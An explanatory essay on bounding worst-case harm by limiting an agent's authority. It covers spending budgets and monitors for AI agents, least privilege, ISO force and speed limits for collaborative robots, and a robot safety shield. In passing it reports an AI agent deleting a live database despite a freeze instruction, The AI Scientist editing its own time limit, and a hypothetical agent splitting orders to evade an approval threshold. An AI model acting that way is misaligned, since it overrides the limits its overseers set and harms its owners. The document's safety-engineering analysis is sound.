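# Bounding worst-case harm by limiting what an agent can do, from collaborative robots to software agents

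## Authority, judgment and worst-case harm

A robot arm on an assembly line may touch the worker it passes parts to. A software agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision, may charge a household's card when it buys groceries. Engineers can make either one safer by improving its decisions, so that the arm rarely moves while a hand is in its path and the program rarely orders far too much food. They can also limit the harm any decision could cause, by fitting a motor too weak to break a finger or issuing a card that declines charges above a set sum. Machine builders and computer-security engineers have set such limits for decades. The practice matters for AI agents because companies now give them payment cards, passwords and access to live databases.

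Nobody can yet prove that an AI model will decide well in every situation, but an engineer can often prove that a payment card will not pay out more than $300. The value of proving such a limit depends on the meaning of a few terms that people use loosely.

### The terms

An agent's *authority* is the set of effects it can cause through the powers, credentials, money and permissions it holds. Its *judgment* is the process it uses to choose among the actions open to it. Either can be large while the other is small. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, makes the same distinction. It argues that a capable system can analyse a problem and recommend an action without having the power to carry it out, and that its operational authority should not grow automatically as its performance improves. For example, a system that recommends a change to a firewall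 needs less authority than one that makes the change (*Accountable partial understanding*, 2026).

Lawyers use "authority" differently. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a program sent to buy eggs, which has the "implied authority" to look for the best price and might exceed that authority by misreading what its owner would want. In the engineering sense, authority doesn't depend on what the owner would want. If the program's card will pay for a television, buying one is within its authority. Computer scientists also distinguish authority from permission, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) sets out to define the difference formally. Roughly, permission covers what a program may do directly, and authority covers everything it can bring about, including through others. A program with no card still has most of the authority of one with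 a card if a parent pays for everything on its shopping list without reading it.

A *hard limit* is a restriction that something outside the agent's decision process enforces, and that no choice within the agent's granted powers can exceed. The *enforcement point* is the component that checks an action before it takes effect. For the grocery program, it is the bank's payment system. An instruction to the program to stay under $300 is not a hard limit, because the program's own judgment determines whether it complies. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on spending bounds for agents, cites a case from July 2025 in which an agent acknowledged an instruction not to touch a live system and then deleted its database. Nothing between the instruction and the database enforced the freeze. The paper also reports a defect in its own software's enforcement that was found only after the paper's results had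 been proved. Asking which test fails if someone deletes the enforcement would have exposed the defect earlier.

A limit offers little protection if the agent can rewrite it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of The AI Scientist, an agent that runs research experiments by itself. When some of its experiments exceeded the time limit set by its developers, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

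*Worst-case harm* is the greatest harm that any sequence of permitted actions could cause, however unlikely the sequence. *Survivable harm* is harm from which the party who bears it can recover and carry on, so the term has no clear meaning until someone names that party. A $300 loss may annoy one household and leave another unable to pay its rent. A shop can recover when its ordering program sends a parcel to the wrong city, but the customer waiting for the medicine inside may not. A definition of harm can also leave people out. ISO 12100, the international standard for machine safety, which Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) reproduces, counts only physical injury and damage to health, so a robot that wrecks its owner's stock has caused no harm by that definition. Reid and colleagues suggest looking separately at organisations, individuals and society, and asking how far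 and how fast each harm can spread and whether anyone can reverse it. The last question separates a payment that a bank can refund from the loss of an eye, which is permanent.

### The bound

Suppose a limit confines the agent to a set *A* of action sequences, that is, every run of actions, long or short, that the limit lets through. Write *h*(*s*) for the harm that the sequence *s* would do in the worst circumstances the agent might meet, and let *B* be the greatest value of *h* over the whole of *A*. Then

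*h*(*s*) ≤ *B* for every *s* in *A*.

Whatever the agent does, it carries out some sequence in *A*, so it causes harm of at most *B*. This holds whether the agent is clever, broken or taken over by a thief, because the proof does not depend on how the agent chooses. Tightening the limit shrinks *A*, and the maximum over a smaller set cannot be larger, so *B* never rises. Since harm falls on different parties, each party needs its own *h* and its own *B*. The grocer's worst case, for example, differs from the household's.

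The proof is trivial, but its premises are hard to satisfy. The limit must actually confine the agent to *A*, and *h* must measure the harm that people care about.

*Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) gives an example for AI agents that run in a loop. A governor counts the actions the agent commits and halts the run once the count reaches a budget *K*. Up to *m* actions can go through between checks. At the last check that let the run continue, the count was at most *K* − 1, and at most *m* more actions followed, so the total cannot exceed *K* + *m* − 1. With a budget of 100, checking after every five actions allows at most 104 actions, and checking after every action allows at most 100. "No probabilistic hypothesis and no model output enters this argument," the paper states. For actions that escape the count, the paper bounds only the average, which is at most *m*/*δ*, where *δ* is the chance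 in each round that a monitor flags the run. With five actions a round and a monitor that flags one round in ten, the average is at most 50 uncounted actions, but an unlucky run could contain many more.

A harm budget can also depend on judgment, even if it looks like a hard limit. *CASEL* (2026) describes a ledger that adds up the estimated harm of each action an agent takes directly and blocks any action that would push the total over a budget. Expected harm then stays within the budget if every estimate is at least as high as the true expected harm of that action. The paper calls this "conditional accounting, not a reliability guarantee", which seems right. If the estimator rates deletions as harmless, the agent can delete everything while adding almost nothing to the total.

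*Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids estimates at run time by fixing the ratings in advance. At deployment, the infrastructure assigns each resource a "blast radius" between 0 and 1. An agent can reach only resources that are within its scope and whose rating fits within its remaining budget, which the system updates before each action goes ahead. For example, an agent with a ceiling of 0.5 that has used 0.3 cannot touch a resource rated 0.4. If it delegates to a helper, the helper inherits the 0.3 already used, so an attacker who captures the helper gains only the budget left at that point in the chain. The bound holds however badly the agents behave, but it limits the total of the assigned ratings rather than the harm itself. If an operator mistakenly rates the customer database at 0.05, an agent could do serious damage while staying within its budget.

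*B* limits how much harm an agent can do, but not how often, and an agent can reach that limit every day. Suppose a careful program has free use of an account holding $200,000 and on any given day has one chance in 10,000 of losing all of it. A careless program can lose at most $300 a day, and does so one day in ten. Over a year the careful program loses about $7,000 on average and the careless one about $11,000. But the careful program also has a roughly 3.6% chance of wiping out the account within the year. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on whether the owner could carry on without the $200,000, and a limit is most valuable when the owner could not. Limits and better judgment can also be used together, since better judgment would make the careless program's losses rarer without changing the $300 limit.

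A good record per action does not bound the harm of a whole run. *G-CARB* (2026) proves this with a construction in which a run scores zero if no harm occurred and one divided by the number of permitted actions if harm did occur. The target is a score of at most 1%. A run with 99 harmless actions and one disastrous one scores exactly 1% and passes, because the harmless actions dilute the harmful one. An agent can therefore meet the target even if half of its runs end in disaster this way.

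### Per-action, rate and cumulative limits

A *per-action limit* caps the effect of a single action. A limit of $50 per purchase doesn't alone bound the grocery program's total spending, because the program can keep buying. A *rate limit* caps how many actions or how much effect can occur per unit of time. Adding a limit of 20 purchases a day caps the program's daily spending at 20 × $50 = $1,000. A *cumulative limit* caps the summed effect of all actions over a stated period or task. A cap of $300 a day lowers the daily worst case to $300, however the program divides the money among its purchases.

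The period a cap covers matters as much as the amount. A $300 cap that resets every midnight permits $109,500 in a year. An owner who could survive losing $300 but not $109,500 needs a second cap over a longer period, or needs to be sure that somebody will notice the losses and cancel the card within a few days. Relying on somebody to notice may be reasonable, but it makes the limit on losses depend on a person's judgment again.

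Per-action limits are popular because they are easy to write and check. Many office approval rules take this form, and *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a ceiling on any single action by AI agents that deal with bank customers. Force limits for robots that work beside people apply to one contact at a time, whereas spending caps for AI agents aim to limit the total. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which only single actions have a ceiling. Two AI agents run a retailer's purchasing, one to keep shelves full and the other to conserve cash. The cash agent introduces an approval threshold for orders, and the stock agent responds by splitting its purchases into orders of $9,999, just below the threshold. Ten of those orders total $99,990 without a single approval, though neither agent has broken the limit or needs to be malicious.

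All the figures for the grocery program bound only money. A $6 jar of peanut butter is well within every one of them, but delivering it to a child with a peanut allergy could cause serious harm.

### Where the practice comes from

Limiting what an agent can do to bound worst-case harm has two engineering roots, one of which is machine safety. ISO 12100 treats risk as a combination of the severity of harm and its probability, and designers may reduce either. They must first remove or reduce the hazard through the design of the machine itself. Guards and protective devices come next, for whatever design cannot deal with. Warnings and instructions come last and may not substitute for the other measures. The Standards Malaysia edition explains that protection built into the machine is likely to stay effective, whereas "even well-designed safeguarding can fail or be violated" and people may not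 follow instructions. Its examples of safe design include keeping the force of a moving part too low to hurt anyone, and limiting the part's mass or speed to limit its kinetic energy. Kinetic energy varies with the square of speed, so an arm moving at half speed has a quarter of the energy. The standard also requires designers to consider the highest foreseeable severity even when its probability is not high.

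Limits that depend on a controller don't quite fit this order. The 2010 text includes control systems that keep a machine within a safe range and speed among its measures of safe design. The draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), moves the requirements for control systems one step down, to the chapter on safeguarding, and extends the standard's scope to machine learning. (The revision was still a draft in the summer of 2026, when the German standards body took comments on DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) until 14 September.) The move makes sense because a control system can fail. A weak motor and a strong motor with a cut-off both cap the force of an arm, but if the cut-off fails, the strong motor's full force is available again. The grocery program offers the same choice between a prepaid card with $300 on it, which resembles the weak motor, and a credit card with a software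 check, which resembles the strong motor with a cut-off.

European law imposes the same order of preference. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 according to the testing company Intertek (2025), adds rules for machines whose behaviour changes through learning. These rules come close to a legal definition of a hard limit. The machines' control systems must not cause them to act beyond their defined task and movement space, and manufacturers must prevent the machines from changing their own settings or rules if that could create a hazard.

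The other root is in computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder stated the principle of *least privilege*: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. They wrote that the principle mainly "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". Their example is the military rule of "need-to-know", which lets people see only the secrets their work requires. Earlier in the paper, they use an airline to show why users of one system may need different authority, and that case also illustrates least privilege. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, and a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline might withhold the list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes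 to the right level of management. This arrangement does not depend on the reservation agent's judgment, even if that judgment is excellent.

Two companion principles bring least privilege close to a hard limit. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Fail-safe defaults require it to refuse any access that nobody has expressly permitted. A mistake in a list of permissions then tends to block legitimate access, which users soon report, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow access that should be refused, which may go unnoticed. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles because no one knew how to build a system without flaws, and the mechanism that enforces these limits can have flaws too.

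Least privilege blocks some useful work, because nobody knows in advance exactly what a job will require. An agent may be unable to do something it could have done well without the limit, or may do it more slowly. A $300 spending cap stops a runaway program from overspending, but it also stops an agent from shopping for a wedding. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), judge access controls both by how well they distribute the rights that cooperation needs and by how well they stop the spread of rights that would create vulnerabilities.

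Organisations have always faced that trade-off with their staff. Reid and colleagues point out that a company limits what its employees can do rather than regulating how they think. It gives them roles with fixed permissions, requires the board's approval for certain decisions by even an experienced manager, and lets only designated people authorise large expenditures. Reid and colleagues recommend that developers likewise control what an AI agent can do instead of trying to perfect its reasoning, and that these controls complement human oversight and monitoring. They also say the comparison fails on accountability, because an AI agent does not answer for its actions. A cashier who empties the till faces dismissal and probably the police, so deterrence protects the money as well as the lock. An AI agent has no job to lose, so preventing harm depends more on limiting what it can do.

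## Contact limits for robots that work beside people

Factories have traditionally fenced people off from moving robots, because an arm strong enough to lift an engine part can also break a rib. But a fence rules out jobs in which a person and a robot must handle the same part. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), the specification known as ISO/TS 15066, covers four ways for people and robots to share a workspace. A robot can stop when somebody comes near, slow down as they approach, or move only when a person guides it by hand. The fourth way, *power and force limiting*, allows the robot to bump into people while it works, as long as the force and pressure of the contact stay below set limits for each part of the body.

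In practice, keeping a collision below the force limit mostly means capping the robot's speed. Safety functions in the robot's controller enforce the cap regardless of what the motion-planning program commands. Most of the difficulty is in working out how low the cap must be.

In 2016 ISO expected the limit values to "evolve in future editions". In February 2025 it moved them into Annex M of the new edition of its main standard for robot installations, *Robotics* (ISO 10218-2:2025). The values did not change, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) point out in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of how engineers derive and use them. The annex is "informative", so it offers guidance but imposes no requirements.

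### Where the force limits come from

The limits start from the force at which contact becomes painful. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, steadily raising the force until the volunteer pressed a button to signal that pressure had turned into pain. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, a summary from the German accident insurers who paid for the work, gives a median threshold of 15 newtons (N) at the chewing muscle, roughly the weight of a 1.5 kg bag of flour, and 58 N at the pad of the index finger. Thresholds at the finger pad varied widely, from 35 N or less for the most sensitive tenth of volunteers to 102 N or more for the least sensitive tenth. The 12,047 measurements left 16 small bruises. DGUV concluded that pain thresholds are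 a safe limit for clamping and pressing on healthy people, but warned that the results do not readily carry over to sick people.

The Mainz study supplied only some of the limits in the standard. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022), the pressure limits come from the Mainz volunteers, while the force limits for blunt contact are provisional estimates from older literature. Zanella and colleagues trace both kinds of limit to Mainz and to earlier German recommendations. But the insurers' own account, DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), agrees with the 2022 paper in mentioning only pressure values as the study's contribution to the limits.

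The pressure limits are set at the 75th percentile of the thresholds, so a load at the limit would already have hurt about three quarters of the volunteers. A robot that meets the standard can therefore cause pain. The limits should still prevent injury, which takes more force. In early studies cited by Behrens and colleagues, bruising and swelling began at about three times the level at which pain began. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han and colleagues, 2022) found a similar gap between first pain and the most that 40 men could bear. Depending on the body part, average pain onset ranged from 24 to 107 N, and the bearable maximum from 90 to 430 N.

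People tolerate a brief blow better than a sustained squeeze. The standard therefore doubles the limits for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the skull, forehead and face. The limit for the hand, for example, rises from 140 N to 280 N. Behrens and colleagues tested this on 112 people, using a plunger for the squeeze and a pendulum for the blow. With a blunt surface, people tolerated on average 1.8 times as much force in a blow as in a squeeze, so doubling is roughly right overall. But the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7, so doubling sets the limit too high for some parts of the body.

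The test results support some of the standard's values better than others. The proposed limits for the palm are 150 N for a squeeze and 330 N for a blow, a little above the standard's figures. For the abdomen, the proposed limits are 60 N and 90 N, while the standard allows 110 N and 220 N. A robot that meets the standard could therefore hit a worker's abdomen with more than twice the force that these tests support.

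Behrens and colleagues also doubt the Mainz pressure readings. When they tested eleven people with the same kind of plunger, the Mainz values were on average nearly three times as high as theirs. At the abdomen the Mainz figure was 335 newtons per square centimetre, which should correspond to a total force of about 335 N on tissue that soft, but the Mainz team had measured 36 N there. Eleven people is a small sample, but a separate study of 90 men also produced values much closer to theirs.

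### From a force limit to a speed limit

Engineers have to limit a blow before it lands, so they convert the force limit into a speed limit. The standard's model of a collision has two masses with a spring between them. One mass, *M*, is the share of the robot's mass that takes part in the blow. The other, *m*, is the mass of the body part. The spring represents the person's tissue and has stiffness *k*. The robot arrives at speed *v* while the person stands still. (If the person is moving too, *v* is the speed at which the two approach each other.)

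Before contact, the robot has kinetic energy ½*Mv*². As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up, until both move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that common speed is *Mv*/(*M* + *m*). At this moment the spring is at its shortest and the force on the person is at its peak. The two masses together still carry kinetic energy of ½*M*²*v*²/(*M* + *m*), and the rest of the robot's original energy has gone into the tissue:

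energy absorbed by the tissue = ½*μv*², where *μ* = *Mm*/(*M* + *m*).

The quantity *μ* is called the *reduced mass*, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring under a force *F* stores energy of *F*²/2*k*. If *F* is the greatest force allowed, the tissue may absorb at most *F*²/2*k*, so

½*μv*² ≤ *F*²/2*k*.

Solving for *v*, and using the fact that 1/*μ* = 1/*M* + 1/*m*, gives the speed limit:

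*v* ≤ (*F*/√*k*) × √(1/*M* + 1/*m*).

The 2016 specification derives the same formula by assuming that the robot and the person do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because any bounce happens after the force has peaked and so can't change the peak.

The face makes a good example because it has the lowest force limit. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reprint the standard's values for it: a greatest force of 65 N, a stiffness of 75 N per millimetre (75,000 N per metre) and a mass of 4.4 kg. For the robot, take the Franka Emika Panda, a light arm with an effective mass of 5.545 kg when it carries nothing. Then

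- *F*/√*k* = 65/√75,000 = 0.237,
- √(1/5.545 + 1/4.4) = √0.408 = 0.638,
- *v* ≤ 0.237 × 0.638 = 0.15 metres per second.

Zanella and colleagues also arrive at 0.15 m/s. The tissue may absorb only 65²/150,000 = 0.028 joules (J), about the energy a golf ball gains by falling six centimetres. It compresses by less than a millimetre.

According to the formula, a heavier robot needs to go only a little slower. As *M* grows, 1/*M* shrinks towards zero, so even for a robot of unlimited mass, the limit for the face falls only from 0.15 m/s to 0.11 m/s. Because the head can move, a massive robot pushes it up to the robot's own speed, and the tissue absorbs only the energy of that push. But the robot keeps almost all of its energy, which can do further harm if the head then hits a wall.

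### Where the guarantee fails

In *clamped contact* the body part is trapped, for example between the robot and a table, and cannot recoil. Zanella and colleagues model this by treating *m* as infinite, so that 1/*m* disappears from the formula and the tissue absorbs all of the robot's kinetic energy. This lowers the Panda's speed limit for contact with the face from 0.15 to 0.10 m/s.

Clamping makes a bigger difference to light body parts, which would otherwise recoil easily. The standard gives the hand a mass of 0.6 kg and the same stiffness as the face. As Zanella and colleagues read the standard, its clamping calculation uses the lower force limit for sustained contact but still assumes the body part can recoil. That would allow the Panda to approach a hand at 0.69 m/s. But if the hand is pinned against a table, a blow at that speed produces a peak force of about 450 N, more than three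 times the 140 N limit. Keeping the force at 140 N requires a speed of 0.22 m/s.

Engineers may disagree about which contacts count as clamped. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that the 2016 text of ISO/TS 15066 first defines clamped contact by whether the body part can move, and later adds that the contact must last for an extended time. If an arm pins a hand against a table for a tenth of a second and then backs off, as many modern arms do when they detect a collision, the contact is clamped under the first definition but not the second. The researchers arrived at speeds of 0.40, 0.55 or 1.29 m/s for the same Franka arm and hand, depending on how they interpreted the text and estimated the robot's mass.

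The researchers then measured the forces that four different arms exerted on a test device. They left the highest speeds out of the hand tests because they expected the force to exceed the 500 N that the device could take. Even the cautious speeds did not reliably keep the force within the limit. An arm made by Techman produced 427 N at 0.28 m/s, against a limit of 280 N, although the researchers had treated the hand as immovable and had probably overestimated the arm's mass, both of which should have made the speed safer. They concluded that nobody should use the formula to predict the force of such blows to the hand.

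The speed limit also covers only the initial impact. The motors can then keep squeezing a trapped hand, so a separate limit on the arm's force has to keep the squeeze below 140 N. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) lists the safety settings of the UR10e, a popular arm from Universal Robots. The second strictest setting caps the force at the tool at 120 N, but the loosest allows 250 N.

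The limits also assume that contact is blunt, which isn't true of sharp tools and workpieces. The same force does more damage through a smaller contact area because it puts more pressure on the skin. Zanella and colleagues note that the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area, and that the tabulated forces assume an area of at most one square centimetre. By that rule, a contact area of a tenth of a square centimetre would cut the Panda's permitted speed from 0.15 m/s to 0.015 m/s. Under the 2016 specification, engineers should instead avoid sharp contact altogether, which is hard if the robot handles sheet metal.

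Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, tested sharp objects on pigs' feet in place of human hands. In 1,080 collisions, a metal wedge, edge or thin sheet struck the foot at an angle, and the foot could swing away. They saw no cuts or abrasions below 0.78 J with the edge or below 1.10 J with the sheet. Their earlier tests suggest that a head-on blow breaks the skin at less than half the energy. The formula lets the Panda approach at 1.39 m/s when the hand is free to recoil. At that speed the arm carries 5.4 J, about seven times the threshold for the edge. A speed that is acceptable for a padded gripper could therefore be dangerous if the same arm is holding sheet metal.

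Another weak point is the standard's estimate of the robot's effective mass, which is the load plus half the mass of the moving parts. The true value depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. In the 2022 tests, the estimate for the Franka arm was 5.54 kg, while a calculation from its posture gave 2.9 kg. An overestimate like this makes the robot slower than necessary, and Zanella and colleagues find that the standard usually overestimates. But in some postures the true value is higher than the estimate, and then the limit no longer protects the person. In clamped contact, the force grows with the square root of the robot's mass, so if the true mass is twice the estimate, the force is 41% too high. Good data can also be hard to get. Kirschner and colleagues found reliable manufacturer figures for only one of their four arms.

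Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose lowering the effective mass with software, by controlling the motors so that the arm yields to a push as a lighter arm would. In simulation, this allowed higher speeds within the standard's limits. However, the safety of those speeds would depend on the software working properly during the collision, which isn't necessary with an arm that is physically light.

The values for the human body are approximate as well. Of the 29 test sites, only the chewing muscle is on the face below the temples, so the value for the face is in practice a value for the cheek. No site represents the eye or the front of the throat. Doctors advising Behrens and colleagues would not let them test the neck muscle because a blow there might damage important nerves, so the team estimated its limits, 70 N and 110 N, from measurements at the temple. The standard allows 150 N for the neck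 and twice that for a brief blow.

The hand is probably the most important body part to get right. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues think robots are more likely to injure hands and fingers than the head, chest or neck, citing German accident statistics and an analysis of severe injury reports in the United States. The 2022 tests also found the formula least reliable for the hand. Forces on the back were well below the predictions, but most of the speeds listed for the back are much lower than the formula gives with the standard's values (0.63 m/s instead of about 1.0 m/s for the Franka arm, for example). Low forces are therefore expected, even though they look like the opposite error to the one found for the hand.

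The formula can also be too strict. Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions with three robots and found cases in which an arm could move at up to four times the calculated speed and still meet the force limits. The formula does not include how the arm reacts to a collision, which makes a large difference. Like Kirschner and colleagues, they recommend measuring the forces on the actual installation.

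Power and force limiting is a per-action limit, so it doesn't stop a robot from bumping the same forearm a thousand times in a shift. Zanella and colleagues note that existing standards do not address the strain and overuse injuries that long or repeated contact can cause. In the Mainz study, bruises appeared only from the second round of measurements on, which suggests that repetition may matter even near the pain threshold. Still, the total is much less worrying here than it is with money, because a worker recovers from a bump that causes no injury, while the amounts spent on repeated purchases add up.

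### Collaborative applications and collaborative robots

Manufacturers sell light, rounded arms with collision detection as "collaborative robots", or cobots. The 2025 standard uses "collaborative" to describe applications rather than robots. According to ISO, an application includes the robot, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. Zanella and colleagues see the change as a response to the belief that cobots are safe by design, which can lead companies to neglect other precautions.

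The change makes sense because the speed limit depends on the job as well as the arm. The same arm needs a different limit if it picks up a heavier part, gets a sharper tool or has a table moved close enough to trap a hand. ISO gives the example of a robot that may handle a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, or a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. The settings matter just as much, since the loosest setting of the UR10e allows the tool to move at 5 m/s, about fifty times the Panda's limit for a trapped face. The bound on harm therefore comes from how a company sets up a particular job, not from buying a cobot, and the company has to check the bound again whenever the job changes.

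The new standard covers only workplaces where public access is barred or restricted and the people near the robot are working adults. This scope fits the evidence, since the volunteers in Mainz were healthy people aged 18 to 66. The same limits may not protect a toddler or a frail patient from a robot at home.

### Robots that can fall over

The simple last resort for a fixed arm is to cut the power and let the brakes hold the joints. Cutting the power to a robot that balances on two legs may cause an accident. A 60 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor releases about 530 J if it loses power and topples, which is nearly 19,000 times the energy that the standard allows the tissue of the face to absorb. Much of that energy would go into the floor, but a person underneath could absorb a large share of it. Capping the speed of the robot's arms does not limit this harm, and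 an emergency stop could cause it.

The 2025 standard leaves this problem open because its scope excludes hazards from the mobility of robots on moving platforms. A reader commenting on The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) notes that the standard can apply to a humanoid that does industrial work, but not to the hazards created when it moves around. An engineer could therefore apply the contact limits correctly to a humanoid's hands and still have no bound on the harm the whole machine could do.

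### The cost in speed

Zanella and colleagues calculated how much speed the Panda loses when its controller has to rely on cautious assumptions. They started with the average speed limit when the body part the arm might hit is known, clamping is known to be impossible, and the arm's effective mass is calculated from its posture. They then replaced the calculated mass with the standard's estimate, and finally assumed that clamping was always possible. The table converts their percentages into metres per second for four body parts.

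| Body part | Calculated mass, no clamping | Standard's mass estimate, no clamping | Standard's mass estimate, clamping possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 1.74 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Forearm and wrist | 1.69 | 1.32 | 0.34 |
| Lower leg | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Face | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

A controller that cannot detect which body part is in the way must apply the limit for the face. If clamping is also possible, the arm may move at only 0.10 m/s, even when only a person's stomach is within reach. That is 6% of the 1.74 m/s allowed under the best conditions. Moving a part half a metre would take five seconds instead of 0.3, ignoring acceleration and deceleration. For nine of the twelve body regions in the standard, the arm keeps between 5% and 7% of its speed. It keeps 12% for the lower leg, and more for the skull and face because their limits were already low. The paper's caption calls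 these figures reductions, but they are the speeds that remain.

Not knowing which body part the robot might hit accounts for most of this loss of speed. For the abdomen, using the cruder estimate of the robot's mass lowers the limit from 1.74 to 0.99 m/s. Having to assume that the robot might hit the face lowers it to 0.15 m/s, and allowing for possible clamping lowers it to 0.10 m/s. Sensors that track people could restore much of the speed, but the bound would then depend on the sensors. According to Zanella and colleagues, most industrial installations don't use them, partly because the technology is immature and partly because many smaller companies prefer something simpler and cheaper.

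Padding can also restore some of the robot's speed, without any need to track where people are. Svarny and colleagues extended the formula to include a soft cover that absorbs energy as it compresses. Their example pad compresses by 16 millimetres and stores up to 0.38 J, about three times what the tissue of a trapped hand may absorb under the 140 N limit. The pad doubles the calculated speed limit for a trapped hand, from 0.13 to 0.26 m/s for the UR10e and from 0.16 to 0.32 m/s for a lighter arm made by KUKA.

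Checking the limits also takes time. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues needed about 50 minutes to find a safe speed for one contact point and one body part. They estimate that three contact points and two body parts would take more than five hours, and a company has to repeat the work whenever it changes the installation. A factory that makes the same product for years can easily spare that time, but for a small workshop that switches products every week, the repeated checks could cancel out much of the benefit of a robot that is supposed to be easy to move between jobs.

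The largest gain in speed would come from tolerating more pain. The speed limit is proportional to the force limit, so if injury begins at three times the force at which pain begins, a limit just below injury would allow almost three times the speed. Behrens and colleagues ask whether limits based on the onset of pain are too conservative, and want researchers to discuss standards that permit somewhat more severe contact. But there is still little evidence on where injury begins, and they know of only one pilot study that has examined it in several people. Raising the limit would also expose workers to harder blows, while most of the benefit of the extra speed would go to their employer.

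## A robot experiment that replaces a fixed limit with an adaptive one

A fixed speed limit slows a robot down even when nobody is within reach, and it must be low enough to protect the most fragile body part the robot might hit. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes SARA shield, a program developed at the Technical University of Munich that adjusts the limit from moment to moment according to the person's position. The program sits between the robot's motors and the software that plans its movements, and it allows a movement only after checking what that movement could do to anyone nearby.

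### How the shield checks a movement

The shield runs about 167 times a second on the team's robot, a Schunk arm. In each cycle it takes the next short step from the planner and adds a braking manoeuvre that would stop the arm completely. It then calculates every position that the arm and each part of the person's body could reach during the step and the stop. The arm's positions are easy to predict because it follows a planned path. For the person, the shield assumes that no body part moves faster than 1.6 metres per second. If the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, for example, a hand could be anywhere within 48 centimetres of its present position, plus an allowance for measurement error and delay.

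If the two sets of positions don't overlap, contact is impossible and the arm can move at full speed. If they overlap, the shield checks whether the arm could trap the person against something fixed, such as a table, or between two of its own links. Some cases are easy to rule out, because a gap wider than a head cannot trap a head, and an arm moving away from a table cannot crush a hand against it. Two hands together could fill a gap that is too wide to trap one hand, so the shield also treats body parts that might touch each other as a single, thicker part.

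Finally, the shield compares the arm's kinetic energy with a limit that depends on the body part, the shape of the tool and whether the contact could trap the person. For blunt tools, the limits come from the ISO standard and are 0.49 J for the hand and 0.11 J for the face. The limits for sharp tools come from earlier collision experiments by Kirschner and colleagues. For a sharp edge hitting a hand, the limit is 0.02 J if the hand could be trapped and 0.375 J if it could not. Since kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, ruling out trapping lets an arm with an edged tool move more than four times as fast.

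The movement passes only if every link of the arm is safe for every body part from the start of the step to the end of the stop. Otherwise the arm carries out the last stopping manoeuvre that passed.

Some of the limits are less cautious than they look. Under the standard's spring model, 0.11 J produces a force of about 128 N on the face, almost twice the 65 N limit. The limits for sharp tools are meant to prevent broken skin rather than pain, so the shield lets a wedge-shaped tool hit a free hand with 2.0 J, four times the energy it allows for a blunt tool. That blow might hurt a good deal even if it doesn't break the skin.

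### Why the planner does not matter

The safety argument is a proof by induction. The arm starts at rest, which is safe. Suppose it starts some later cycle with a stopping manoeuvre that has passed the check. The next check covers both the planner's next step and a new stop from the point where that step ends. If both pass, the arm takes the step. If either fails, the arm carries out the old stop. In both cases the arm makes only movements that have passed the check, and it begins the next cycle either at rest or with a safe way to stop.

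The proof holds however the planner chose the step, whether the planner is a carefully tested program, a neural network in its first hour of training or a random number generator. The shield is therefore a hard limit with respect to the planner. It also has a fail-safe default, since the arm stops unless the shield has verified that moving is safe. But the proof covers only harm from being hit or trapped by the arm, so a bad planner could still drop a heavy part on somebody's foot.

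In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) tested an earlier version of the shield on planners trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. This version was stricter and had to stop the arm before any contact. In simulation, the arm worked beside a recorded person who walked up to a table and used a wrench. When the arm had to reach random targets, the unshielded planner hit the person in about 20% of runs. In a second experiment, where the person blocked the direct route, it hit the person in almost every run during the first half of training and in about a quarter of runs later on. With the shield, the moving arm never hit the person in either experiment, although the person sometimes walked into the arm after it had stopped.

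The shield didn't make the planner less useful, either. With random targets, both planners eventually succeeded about 65% of the time. In the second experiment, only the shielded planner learned to go around the person. Each collision ended the run, so the unshielded planner had fewer chances to discover the detour.

The next step was to allow some contact. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for training such planners, includes a version of the shield that slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second before it touches anyone. The 2024 shield replaces that speed limit with the energy limits.

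### How much work the robot gets done

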